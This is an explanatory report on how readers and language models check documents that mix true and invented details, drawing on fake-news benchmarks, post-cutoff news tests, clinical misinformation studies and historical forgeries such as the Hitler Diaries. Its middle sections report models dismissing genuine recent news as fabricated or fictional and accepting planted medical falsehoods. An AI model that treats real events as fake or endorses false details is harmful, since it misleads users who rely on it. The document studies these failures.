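A lack of checkable details can sometimes count slightly against a writer. Suppose someone claims to have watched the fire with a dozen neighbours and knows that a journalist will follow up the story, but won't name any of the neighbours. The writer may be protecting their privacy, but a writer who had invented them would also have no names to give. The journalist can ask the writer about them, which makes the situation more like an interview. *The New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne also tried asking when they wrote to Median Strategies about its polls, but they received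 no reply.

### The cost of checking a machine-written story

Falsehoods written by language models don't seem to avoid checkable claims at all. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, asked seven models for a total of 5,880 false or misleading articles. Half were to be written from a topic alone, and half by altering a genuine article. Another model then rated the articles from 1 to 5 on each of these questions:

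- How many specific claims does it make that evidence could prove false?
- How much harm could it do if people believed it?
- How authoritative do its sources look?
- How closely does it resemble real journalism?
- How much work would it take to verify?

The lowest rating for the work needed to debunk an article meant that a reader could do it within a minute. The highest meant that several claims needed an expert to check them and that some might be impossible to verify. Two people rated a sample of 100 articles from the text alone, and their ratings agreed reasonably well with the model's.

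Huang and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Articles written from a topic alone averaged between 78 and 99 for specific, falsifiable claims, depending on how the researchers had obtained them. Real news stories are full of such claims, so including them helps a model produce a convincing story, whereas a liar under suspicion has a reason to leave them out.

The invented articles often combined real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, with people who don't exist. A reader can easily confirm that the Federal Reserve is real, but this doesn't show that it employs the economist in the story. Searching for the economist is more useful. A senior official would normally appear on the institution's website, so failing to find one there is evidence against the story. The same search means very little for a storage company's night guard, because the company's website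 probably wouldn't list him anyway.

Huang and colleagues also had a fact-checking agent (a Claude model that could search the web) try to verify the articles. Writing an article cost 1.45 cents on average and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for articles by Grok 4.1 Fast, mostly because writing costs differed. Gemini's articles cost 4.34 cents each and Grok's cost 0.13 cents, while checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article.

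These figures don't include what it would take to settle the claims that the agent couldn't resolve, some of which would have required an expert or unpublished data. Articles rated as needing more verification work tended to have a larger share of claims for which the agent found too little evidence, so it may be possible to estimate roughly from the text alone how hard a story will be to check.

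The agent did much better with true stories, finding support for about 96% of the claims in the genuine articles that the models had been given to alter. This figure may overstate how easy news is to check, since the agent could have found the original article online, or other articles that had copied from it. After the models altered the articles, the agent found support for 25% to 83% of the claims, depending on the method. At the top of that range, a reader who checked three or four claims could easily miss the false one.

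### Events after the training data ends

A language model also has difficulty checking claims about recent events, because its training data stop at a cutoff date. Without a search tool, it can check a claim only against what it learned in training and other text in its context. A true report of an event after the cutoff will often have no support in either.

According to CJR, the version of ChatGPT that denied Nicolás Maduro's capture in January 2026 had a training cutoff of September 2024. Its training data would have contained no record of the capture whether or not it had happened, so the missing record was no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). An American raid on Caracas would have seemed unlikely in 2024, so ChatGPT could reasonably have called the claim surprising and said it had no information about it. Instead, Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking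 news*, it suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation on social media might have caused the confusion.

Google's Gemini 3 made a similar mistake in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince it that the year was 2025. Its training data ran only through 2024, and it had no internet access at first. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025, which it dismissed as fabricated. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accepted the date once it could use real-time information.

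The same month, a newsletter writer asked Gemini 3 to edit an article about recent events in AI. The post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* quotes from a summary of the model's reasoning, in which the model treated the article as "a purely fictional scenario". A user could find this hard to notice, because a model can edit a news story well while treating it as fiction.

These are single conversations, and people are more likely to publish the strange ones. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reports a larger test, which used 195 sets of five news passages. Each set had one fabricated passage and four genuine ones, all more recent than the models' training data. Zhang and Stadie showed four models one passage at a time, along with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated.

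| Model | Fabricated passages it called fabricated | Genuine passages it called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

The models caught nearly every fabrication but also rejected a large share of the real news. Across the four models, a fabricated passage was about twice as likely as a genuine one to be judged fabricated. When fabrications are rare, rejection is therefore weak evidence that an article is fabricated. If one article in 100 were fabricated, only about 2% of the rejected articles would be fabrications.

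The models did much better when they could compare passages. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of the five was fabricated, the models picked the fabricated one 94% of the time. They could evidently detect some difference between invented and real news but lacked a reliable threshold for calling a passage fabricated. Outside an experiment, nobody can tell a model how many of its documents are false.

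A model can sometimes judge a claim about an event that happened after its training cutoff. Guo and colleagues gave a model 800 false claims about eight such events and asked for a verdict on each and the basis for it. For four of the events, including the Paris Olympics and the collapse of the Baltimore bridge, the model reported having no reliable basis for 55% to 63% of the claims. For the 2024 meeting of the World Economic Forum, the figure was 17%. Many conspiracy theories about the Forum are older than the cutoff, and a model doesn't need news from 2024 to reject, for example, the claim that the Forum implants microchips in people. These figures depend on the model's own account of its reasons, which may not be accurate.

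*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in professional fact-checks published after several models' cutoffs. Some of the claims concerned historical events or established policies, so the models could already have learned the facts. A recent date on a document therefore doesn't mean everything in it is new.

A model can handle the remaining claims better if it may leave them undecided. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski instructed the model that checked claims to answer "refuted" only if the evidence contained a statement that contradicted the claim, and "insufficient" if the evidence didn't mention the matter. They found that without this rule, a model tends to treat silence as refutation and so counts too many claims as false. The same rule would suit a model that is checking a claim against its own training. A model following it would have labelled the capture of Maduro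 "insufficient", which would have been a good reason to run a search.

### What search changes

A search tool lets a system check reports that it otherwise couldn't, as long as the system uses it. *Wired* reported in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* that when the magazine asked about Maduro's capture, Claude first replied that it had not happened as far as its training data went, then searched the web and reported the event correctly. ChatGPT did not correct itself.

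Searching costs money and slows down the answer, so chatbots don't do it for every question. CJR explains that automated software determines when to search, and that the companies don't disclose how it works. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question about Maduro as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it.

Hu and colleagues measured how much search helps models answer questions about fast-changing facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of the questions correctly without search and 70.1% with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 34.0% to 64.6%, while a small model, Qwen3-8B, improved only from 11.8% to 16.0%.

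To find out why the two best systems still failed, Hu and colleagues ran them again with only the pages that contained the answer. If a system now succeeded, they put the other search results back. Often the system then failed again, even though the right pages were still included. Conflicting information in the other results was the most common cause of failure. One question was about the record for Album of the Year wins at the Grammys. A search could return a page from before February 2024 that listed a tie at four wins, which was correct at the time, or an unreliable site that had republished the claim in 2026. A model that trusted the newest page would get this question wrong.

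A model can also treat a real event as fictional even after finding it in search results. A user's post from February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, describes asking Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model searched and gave the correct answer, Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had called the search results "alternate reality or satire" because they had dates in 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. The user found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually, but wasted a lot of effort first.

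A search for a published fact-check is more likely to help with a false claim than with a true one. According to figures that Wack and Warren cite, only 11% of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact and 29% of those by Snopes reach a verdict of "true" or "mostly true". X's Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts, doesn't display notes that confirm a post is accurate, though contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts Wack and Warren studied.

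Many people seem to want true claims confirmed. Of the posts that users questioned and Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Grok makes mistakes, but an earlier study cited by Wack and Warren found that it agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with one another. If roughly half of questioned posts are true, and fact-checkers seldom confirm true claims, then failing to find a confirmation is only weak evidence against a report.

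## Whether true details vouch for the others

A reader who has confirmed the warehouse's name, its address and the rain may start to feel more confident about the guard and the drums. The reasoning behind this has three steps:

1. The details that the reader could check are true.
2. So the writer is accurate.
3. So the details that the reader couldn't check are probably true.

Finding that some details in a document are true doesn't show that the rest are, because readers don't pick which details to check at random. If a buyer picks ten bolts at random from a crate and finds them all sound, most of the others are probably sound too, because a faulty bolt was as likely to be picked as a good one. But readers check what they can find in registers, maps and weather records, and a fabricator can look in the same places. The details that pass are therefore the ones a fabricator was most likely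 to get right.

The third step can fail even when the writer is honest. Someone who copied the address from a sign may have misheard the guard's name or guessed the number of drums. One accurate detail best supports another when the writer learned both in the same way. If the alarm time and the number of drums both came from one inspector's notebook, confirming the time makes the number more believable.

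### An honest writer and a fabricator

Suppose that either an honest writer or a fabricator wrote the warehouse report. The honest writer passes on what they learned at the scene, while the fabricator knows nothing about the fire, looks up a few public facts and invents the rest. Before checking anything, the reader puts the probability that the writer is honest at 0.7, or odds of about 2.33 to 1.

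Each of the three public facts has a 0.97 probability of passing a check if the writer is honest, since even honest people mistype addresses. If the writer is a fabricator, the probability is 0.95. Treating the three checks as independent for each kind of writer, the likelihood ratio when all three pass is

(0.97 / 0.95)³ ≈ 1.06.

This raises the odds that the writer is honest from 2.33 to about 2.48, and the probability from 0.70 to 0.71. The reader would need to confirm about 180 such facts to reach a probability of 0.99.

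Now suppose investigators publish the alarm log a year later, and it has an entry for 03:17. An honest writer would have given the right minute with a probability of 0.9, and a fabricator with a probability of 0.01. The fabricator's probability is higher than the 1 in 1,440 chance of a blind guess because a fabricator might have heard the fire engines go past. The likelihood ratio is 90, which raises the odds of honesty to about 224 to 1, a probability above 0.99.

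The last column of the table shows how this affects another inside detail, such as the 412 drums, if honest writers and fabricators each get it right as often as they get the alarm time right.

| What the reader has confirmed | Writer is honest | Number of drums is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Three public facts | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Three public facts and the alarm time | 0.996 | 0.90 |

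The probability for the drums can't rise above 0.90 in this example, because even an honest writer gets one such detail in ten wrong.

Failed checks can matter more than successful ones. If the address had been wrong and the other two public facts right, the probability of honesty would have dropped to about 0.59. If all three public facts had been right but the log had shown a different minute, it would have dropped to about 0.20. So public facts are still worth checking when that is quick, because an error can expose a careless writer or a lazy fabricator.

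A correct public fact is also stronger evidence of honesty when it is harder to look up. If fabricators got each fact right only half the time, three successful checks would raise the probability of honesty to about 0.94. That success rate might have been realistic when finding a company's address in another town meant a trip to a library, but a language model with a search tool can now find all three facts in seconds.

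### Choosing what to check

A reader with limited time should check the details a fabricator could not have known. For the warehouse report, the reader could learn more from one call to the fire investigators about the alarm than from an afternoon with maps and registers.

How much a confirmed detail supports the others depends on what the writer could have known when the report appeared, which may differ from what the reader could easily find. If the investigators had published the log the day before, a fabricator could have copied the exact time from it. The confirmation must also be independent of the report, so a local newspaper that copied the time from the report doesn't count.

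Easily guessed details make poor tests, even when they are secret. A fabricator who writes that the fire brigade arrived within the hour will often be right. The reader should also count the failures, because a fabricator who invents many details has several chances to guess one correctly. With five details and a 1% chance of guessing each one, the chance of getting at least one right is about 5%. A reader who remembers only the match will overestimate how strongly it supports the other details.

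### The Hitler Diaries

Forgers have long mixed real history with invention, as in the *Historia Augusta*, a Roman collection of emperors' lives. The Hitler Diaries are an unusually well-documented case. In April 1983 the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had obtained sixty handwritten volumes of Adolf Hitler's diary. It had paid 9.3 million marks for them. Konrad Kujau, a Stuttgart dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had forged all sixty.

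The diaries had supposedly come from a plane that crashed in eastern Germany in April 1945 with some of Hitler's papers on board. The crash was real, and Hitler's pilot, Hans Baur, had described the flight in a published memoir. Two *Stern* journalists, Gerd Heidemann and Thomas Walde, went to East Germany in 1980 and found the crew's graves. The graves confirmed the crash, which any reader of the memoir could have known about, but were not evidence that the plane had carried diaries. When historians later questioned other papers that Kujau had sold, he told them that a reputable journalist had seen the crash site.

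The contents had the same weakness. In *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*, Henke describes examining several volumes as an archivist at the Bundesarchiv, West Germany's federal archives. Kujau had taken much of his material from the Nazi party's newspaper, the *Völkischer Beobachter*, and from Max Domarus's postwar compilation of Hitler's speeches and proclamations, which gave a nearly continuous record of Hitler's public activities. Many dates and events in the diaries would therefore have matched the published record. A match with both sources might even have looked like two separate confirmations, although Domarus had relied heavily on the newspaper.

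Henke and a colleague, Klaus Oldenhage, worked separately to avoid influencing each other. They found that everything the diary said about new laws had also appeared in newspapers of the time. The diarist usually mentioned a law on the day it was issued, but not the political manoeuvres that had led to it. The diary also left out secret events that historians had since discovered in archives. A real diary could have left out some of these things, but it is hard to believe that a dictator would fill sixty volumes and leave out nearly all of them.

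The archivists also had unpublished government records. In the diary entry for 9 January 1934, Hitler claims to have talked to President Hindenburg to stop him from sparing Marinus van der Lubbe, the Dutchman the Nazis blamed for the Reichstag fire. Reich Chancellery records showed that Hindenburg had already rejected a Dutch plea for mercy on 6 January. Such a check is much more informative than one against a newspaper, because Kujau was unlikely to have seen the records.

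Kujau also repeated many errors from Domarus and the *Völkischer Beobachter*. Shared errors suggest copying, because independent sources rarely make the same unusual mistake. Hitler could in principle have taken an error from the newspaper himself, but not from Domarus, whose book came out after Hitler's death.

Kujau added mistakes of his own by misreading his sources. Domarus correctly recorded that Hitler sent a telegram in August 1937 congratulating Ritter von Epp on the fiftieth anniversary of his joining the army. In the diary, von Epp congratulates Hitler on that anniversary, though Hitler was only 48 at the time.

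Heidemann could have learned the truth in 1981, when he read three entries to Wilhelm Mohnke, a former SS general. The entries described Hitler's visits to Mohnke's old regiment. Mohnke replied that the troops had not yet occupied one of the barracks, that the regiment had received the name used in the diary much later, and that as far as he knew, Hitler had never visited the other barracks. This was the right kind of check, because Mohnke had inside knowledge, but Heidemann dismissed his answers by suggesting that Hitler must have written down what he planned to do.

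The handwriting tests failed because some of the "genuine" Hitler samples that *Stern* gave the experts for comparison were also Kujau's work. Several experts concluded that the writing was Hitler's. They may have been right that the same person wrote the samples and the disputed text.

The quantity of material also reassured people. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, who at first declared the diaries authentic, wondered why anyone would forge sixty volumes when six would have been enough. Kujau later said he had written one volume in three hours. On 6 May 1983, two weeks after *Stern* announced the diaries, the Bundesarchiv said they were forgeries. Laboratory tests had also shown that the paper, ink and binding were too recent.

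### True reports before an important lie

Kujau's borrowed facts were public, but a deceiver with real inside knowledge can pass harder checks. In *From Unreliable Sources*, Tucker describes how an adversary can use one source to feed an intelligence service a large amount of true but unimportant intelligence, let analysts verify it, and then add a single, very harmful falsehood. Analysts who judge sources by the share of their past reports that were true will trust this source most when the falsehood arrives.

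Suppose that in the warehouse example, 69 of 100 possible writers are honest, 30 are fabricators, and one is an insider who reports everything except the cause of the fire as accurately as an honest writer would. Confirming the alarm time nearly rules out the fabricators and raises the probability that the writer is honest to about 98%. But it doesn't help the reader tell an honest writer from the insider, because both are equally likely to get the time right.

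However many true details the reader confirms, the probability that the writer is honest can't rise above 69 in 70, or about 98.6%. If ten of the 100 writers were deceitful insiders and 60 were honest, the limit would be about 86%. The limit depends on how many people have both the knowledge and a reason to lie, so it is probably lower for a spy's report on an enemy's plans than for a neighbour's account of a fire.

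Tucker also points out that a source's record of being right 99 times about minor troop movements may not apply to its report of an invasion. Its record on reports of similar importance would be more relevant, but it may have made few or none. The analyst then has to consider what the source would gain from lying in this case and look for other evidence about the claim.

Tucker goes further and rejects rating a source as more reliable because its reports agree with those of other sources. An adversary can exploit such ratings by running several unreliable sources that back one another up. That risk is a good reason for caution, but rejecting all such ratings is too strict. When the alarm log confirms the minute given in the warehouse report, the reader trusts the writer more. This is justified as long as the writer had no influence over the log and a fabricator would probably have named a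 different minute.

### False details in clinical cases

Medical notes can contain one false detail among many routine ones, which makes them a useful test of how language models handle mixed documents. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short clinical cases and had physicians validate them. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. They gave the cases to six models and collected 5,400 answers.

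According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), an answer counted as a failure if the model endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. Expressing uncertainty, questioning the detail or leaving it out counted as a success. On average, the models failed 66% of the time under standard settings. OpenAI's GPT-4o failed least often, at 53%, and a compact model derived from DeepSeek's failed most often, at over 80%.

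A one-line warning that the input might contain inaccuracies reduced the average failure rate to 44% and GPT-4o's to 23%. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, did not significantly improve the results. But every case contained an invented detail, so a model that doubted everything would have had a perfect score. We can't tell from these results whether the models singled out the invented details or simply doubted more of what they read.

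*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on an experiment in which reminders also cut potentially harmful choices across 20 models from 16.6% to 10.1%. That experiment measured clinical decisions rather than acceptance of planted details, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable.

The 2025 results also don't show that the true details made the invented ones more convincing. Omar and colleagues wrote a short and a long version of each case, but both contained the same medical information. The models did slightly worse on the short versions. Testing whether true details have this effect would require cases with the same invented detail but different amounts of true information around it.

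The cases were also artificial. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classifies the study as not mimicking real-world use, because the researchers misrepresented facts on purpose. Real records contain accidental errors, such as typing mistakes and misheard symptoms, but these may rarely introduce a disease that doesn't exist.

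A larger study by an overlapping team, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, used real hospital records. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* explains that physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of genuine discharge notes, the summaries that hospitals write when patients leave. The researchers also used 140 pieces of medical misinformation from social media and a set of simulated cases. They asked 20 models to identify incorrect or fabricated information, in more than 3.4 million runs. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the institution's own announcement, gives smaller totals of nine models and more than a million prompts.)

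Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that, with neutral wording, the models accepted the false statement in 46.1% of the discharge notes but only 8.9% of the Reddit posts. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. The models missed many such statements even though the researchers had explicitly asked them to look for errors.

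The table compares the models for which separate rates are available. The two studies used different tasks and falsehoods, so their rates shouldn't be ranked against each other.

| Study | Model | Rate of accepting false details |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical cases, 2025 | Compact DeepSeek model | Over 80% |
| Clinical cases, 2025 | GPT-4o | 53%, or 23% with a warning |
| Notes, posts and simulated cases, 2026 | Gemma-3-4b-it | Over 60% |
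| Notes, posts and simulated cases, 2026 | GPT-4o | 10.6% |
| Notes, posts and simulated cases, 2026 | MediPhi | 0%, because it refused to answer nearly everything |

Larger models generally did better in the 2026 study. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) accepted more than 45% of the false statements on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%.

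The models accepted false statements more often in hospital notes than in Reddit posts. This could be because genuine text around a false statement makes it more believable, but there are other explanations. The posts repeated common health rumours, such as claims about the benefits of rectal garlic, which the models may have seen people debunk in their training data. Those claims are also more outlandish than the notes' advice to drink cold milk. The formal style of the notes may also have mattered. A clinical setting alone can't explain the high rate for the notes, because the models rarely accepted false statements in the simulated cases.

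Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, come closer to testing the effect of placing an invented detail among real ones. They asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Twenty were mainly about something that doesn't exist. Another 25 were realistic clinical questions that included an invented detail, such as a made-up bracket system in a list of real ones. The models had no search tool.

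The models made errors that could change a patient's treatment in 29.0% of answers when the fabrication was the main subject, and in 24.8% when it appeared among real details. If true details had made the fabrications much more convincing, the second rate should have been higher. But the comparison is only rough, because the two groups contained different fabrications, and Allaf and Ozcan treated a made-up treatment protocol as more serious than a made-up person.

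The models also differed in how often they expressed any doubt. Across all 45 questions that contained invented details, Claude Opus 4.5 used cautious wording in 42.2% of its answers and Llama 3.3 in 8.9%, with the other models in between. A model can use cautious wording without noticing the invention, for example by adding "may" to a description of a bracket that nobody makes.

Newer models have replaced all those named in these clinical studies, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.3, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. More recent models may be quicker to reject doubtful details. The four that Zhang and Stadie tested on news caught nearly every fabrication, but they also rejected many genuine passages. A clinical model that did the same would flag the made-up syndrome but also question the patient's real blood test.

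## How historians test suspect documents

Historians test documents by external and internal criticism. In external criticism, they examine the document as an object, looking at its material, handwriting and provenance. Internal criticism concerns the text. Historians check whether the language suits the supposed author and date, whether anything belongs to a later time, whether the statements agree with one another, and whether the author could have known what the text contains. The laboratory tests on the Hitler Diaries were external criticism, while the archivists' comparison of the entries with government records was internal.

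### The object and its history

Most external tests compare a suspect document with others of known date and origin. To test the handwriting of a charter, a historian collects undisputed charters from the same place and time, notes how their scribes formed letters and shortened words, and looks for the same habits in the suspect one. Tests of parchment, ink and seals work much the same way.

Old material can't prove that a document is genuine, because a forger can write on it. In 2012 Karen King, a historian at Harvard, presented a scrap of papyrus with a Coptic text in which Jesus mentions a wife. Laboratories found that the papyrus was many centuries old and that the ink was consistent with ancient recipes. But other scholars noticed that much of the wording matched another Coptic text, the *Gospel of Thomas*, apparently including a typing error from an edition posted online in 2002. Then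 in 2016 the journalist Ariel Sabar tracked down the papyrus's owner and found serious problems with the account of its past ownership. King then accepted that it was probably a forgery.

In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel Papebroch argued that many of the oldest monastic charters, which recorded grants of land and privileges, were forgeries. Jean Mabillon, a French Benedictine monk, answered in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*, which set out rules for testing charters. His order relied on such charters, so he had an interest in the result, but he printed engravings of the old scripts to let readers make the comparisons themselves. Papebroch accepted his conclusions.

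Mabillon's method comes down to a series of comparisons with undisputed charters from the same issuer:

1. Did the issuer use this writing material at the time?
2. Does the script match?
3. Do the seal and signatures match?
4. Do the opening words, the titles and the way of giving the date follow the habits of the issuer's clerks?
5. Were the people in the charter alive, and did they hold the offices it gives them?

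Suppose a charter attributed to a seventh-century Frankish king has a date counted from the birth of Christ. The date is suspicious because the king's clerks counted years from the start of his reign. But monks often copied worn charters, and a copyist might have added a date in the style of a later century to a genuine grant. Mabillon's main rule was therefore to judge a charter by all its features together, never by the script or any other feature alone.

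Mabillon worried about excessive doubt as well as forgery. In a supplement of 1704, he argued that without agreed rules scholars would become "hypercritical" and reject genuine charters, which could undermine the monasteries and noble houses whose rights depended on them. This was a real risk because forgery was so common. The historian Anthony Grafton has estimated that perhaps two-thirds of all documents issued to clergy before 1100 are fakes. A historian who rejected them all would usually be right, but would also discard the genuine third.

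How much a suspicious feature matters depends on how common forgery is in the collection. Suppose that an odd date appears in 30% of forged charters and 10% of genuine ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If two-thirds of the charters in an archive are forged, a charter with such a date has about an 86% chance of being forged. If only one in 100 is forged, the chance is about 3%.

### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

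Mabillon could physically examine many of his charters, but the most famous refutation of a forgery relied almost entirely on the document's wording. The Donation of Constantine is a supposed decree of the Roman emperor Constantine, who died in 337. In it, Pope Sylvester has baptised Constantine and cured him of leprosy, and the emperor gives the pope authority over Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Supporters of the papacy cited it for centuries. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla, working only from copies, argued that it was false.

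Valla first considered what such a gift would have led to. If popes had ruled the western empire, they would have appointed governors and issued coins. Valla owned coins of Constantine and later emperors, but nobody had found any that a pope of that period had issued as ruler of Rome. Ancient historians also described Constantine's sons inheriting the whole empire. Although missing evidence is often weak, it counted heavily here because a gift of half an empire would have left many traces.

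He then examined how the text had been passed down. Many readers knew the Donation from Gratian's twelfth-century collection of church law, but Valla pointed out that the oldest copies of the collection didn't contain it, so someone had evidently added it later. This was external criticism, though it required only comparing copies.

The decree's language gave further evidence. It mentions "satraps" among the emperor's leading men, but satraps were governors in ancient Persia, not Roman officials. It also describes a diadem as a crown of gold and jewels, when a diadem in Constantine's time was a band of cloth. Valla mocked the grammar too, but this was a weaker argument, because generations of copyists can spoil good Latin but are less likely to have invented a class of officials.

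Valla's best argument relied on an anachronism. The decree ranks Constantinople among the great seats of the church, but by its own account it was issued soon after Sylvester baptized Constantine, before a city of that name existed. A genuine decree from that time could not have mentioned Constantinople.

Valla had a strong motive to find the Donation false, because he worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting the pope for control of Naples. His motive matters little for his arguments about satraps and Constantinople, which anyone can check with the text and a few dated sources. It matters more for his claim that no emperor would willingly give away so much, because that is a guess about character. Historians now generally date the Donation to the eighth or early ninth century, when writers in Rome did use "satrap" for local notables.

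### Tests that need only the text

A document usually reaches a language model as plain text, without the original paper or handwriting, and often without the file's history or the sender's details. Some models can examine images, but only if somebody supplies them.

| Test | What it requires | Possible with plain text? |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The object | No |
| Handwriting, seals, layout | The object or a good image | No |
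| Provenance | A record of where the document came from | Only if the record comes with the text |
| Language | Other texts by the same author or from the same time | Yes |
| Anachronism | Dated facts from other sources | Yes |
| Consistency | The text itself | Yes |
| What the author could have known | The author's identity, position and date | Partly |
| Copying | Other texts to compare | Yes, with a search tool |

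The fake Uber paper that Casey Newton received failed an external test because the badge was AI-generated, and an internal test because the paper contained mistakes. A model given only the paper's text would have had to rely on the mistakes.

Internal tests can work on the warehouse report too. A reader could compare "FS-2281" with the numbers on files that the inspectors have published. If all of those began with a year, "FS-2281" would count against the report. If the report had been written while the building was still burning and had given the number of drums destroyed, the reader could ask how anyone had counted them.

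Tests of language have probably become weaker, because a language model can imitate many styles fluently. A medieval forger had to imitate the Latin of an earlier century from memory or a few examples. Tests of fact depend less on style, so a fluent imitation of a decree by Constantine would still fail if it mentioned a city that didn't exist yet.

A model also has to be careful with anachronisms. Historians treat details that are too recent for a document's supposed date as evidence against it. A model may instead object to details that are too recent for its own training data, as Gemini 3 did when it dismissed genuine news from 2025 as fabricated. Those details only show the limits of the model's knowledge.

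### The *Historia Augusta*

The *Historia Augusta* shows how much historians can recover from a text that is partly invented. It is a Latin collection of lives of Roman emperors and their rivals, from Hadrian, who came to power in 117, to Carinus, who died in 285. Most of the emperors and many of the events are real. But according to the article "Historia Augusta" on Livius, a website about the ancient world, it also contains about 130 fake documents, such as letters and Senate decrees.

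Many of the inventions come with precise references. In the life of the emperor Tacitus, the author says that readers can find a Senate decree in an ivory book in the sixth bookcase of the Ulpian Library. The library was real and stood in Trajan's Forum in Rome, but the decree is invented. In the life of Clodius Albinus, a rival of the emperor Septimius Severus, the author cites a writer called Cordus for the claim that Albinus once ate 500 figs, 100 peaches, ten melons and 400 oysters. Historians generally think that Cordus never existed. The author often criticises him for recording trivial things, which makes him seem more like a real writer. According to Livius, inventing sources in order to disagree with them is almost certainly unique in ancient literature.

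Even the authors seem to be invented. The manuscripts name six, who supposedly wrote under the emperors Diocletian and Constantine. In 1889 the German historian Hermann Dessau argued that one person had written the whole work several decades later. One piece of evidence is that the life of Severus addresses Diocletian, who gave up power in 305, but borrows from a history that continued to about 360. According to Livius, a computer analysis of the style has confirmed beyond reasonable doubt that there was a single author. That is probably too strong, since later analyses have found differences between groups of lives, which could come from different sources or from more than one writer.

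Historians sort true statements from false ones by comparing them with evidence that the author couldn't have influenced. The *Historia Augusta*'s life of Hadrian credits him with a wall eighty miles long that separated the Romans from the barbarians. Hadrian's Wall in northern England is about 80 Roman miles long, and building inscriptions from it name Hadrian and his governor, Platorius Nepos. Several later Roman writers credited the wall to Severus instead, as does the *Historia Augusta*'s life of Severus. A reader who counted authors would have chosen the wrong emperor. Some of those writers had drawn on the same lost history, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

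Coins can show that a doubtful name in a text belonged to a real person. The *Historia Augusta* mentions a third-century general called Domitianus, and the Greek historian Zosimus lists a Domitianus among the men who rebelled against the emperor Aurelian. In 1900 a coin with the portrait of an emperor Domitianus turned up in France, and many experts dismissed it as a fake. In 2003 a metal detectorist in Oxfordshire found a pot of about 5,000 Roman coins that included a second Domitianus coin, struck from the same dies as the first. Experts now accept that Domitianus briefly claimed the throne. The coins don't support the *Historia Augusta*'s remark that he claimed descent from the first-century emperor Domitian.

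Comparing a document with other authors' work takes more care. Herodian wrote a history of the years from 180 to 238, and many of his statements agree with the *Historia Augusta*. But the *Historia Augusta*'s author used Herodian as a source, so the agreement often comes from copying.

Historians therefore trust different parts of the work to different degrees.

| Part of the work | Where the material came from | How historians use it |
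|---|---|---|
| Lives of recognised emperors up to Heliogabalus, who died in 222 | Largely a lost set of biographies by the senator Marius Maximus | As a source, after checking |
| Lives of co-rulers and usurpers | Mostly invention | Rarely, for facts about their subjects |
| Later lives | Some real histories and much invention | Mainly where other evidence agrees |
| Letters, speeches and decrees quoted in the text | Mostly invention | As evidence about the author, not the emperors |

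The divisions are only approximate. For example, the second half of the life of Heliogabalus is almost entirely fictional and seems meant mainly to make the next emperor look good. A historian therefore still has to ask where the author probably got each passage.

Historians keep using the work because they have little else. Marius Maximus's biographies are lost, and no other continuous set of lives covers the same emperors. If historians rejected the collection because of its forged letters, they would also lose information that survives nowhere else.

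Historians disagree about whether the Historia Augusta was meant to deceive. Livius compares it to a "mockumentary" and suggests that readers enjoyed the game. The introduction to the life of Aurelian supports this view, where the prefect of Rome tells the author to write whatever he likes, since the historians everyone admires were liars too. Ronald Syme, a leading historian of Rome, likewise thought a learned hoaxer had written the work largely for fun. But Norman Baynes argued in 1926 that it was propaganda for the emperor Julian, who tried to restore the pagan religion in the 360s. The question is hard to settle because the date is uncertain, and the author may have been writing a generation or more after Julian's death.

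The fake decrees are false either way, but the author's purpose affects which other statements deserve suspicion. Passages that flatter pagan senators are suspect if the work is propaganda, but the 500 figs are a better warning sign if it is a joke.

### Imagining the forger

Scholars often support a charge of forgery by imagining what a forger would have done. Timo Paananen, who studies early Christian texts and alleged forgeries, objects that the imagined story only has to be coherent, and a clever scholar can tell a coherent story about any feature of any document. Without some other check, scholars could use this method to call any document without a secure provenance a forgery.

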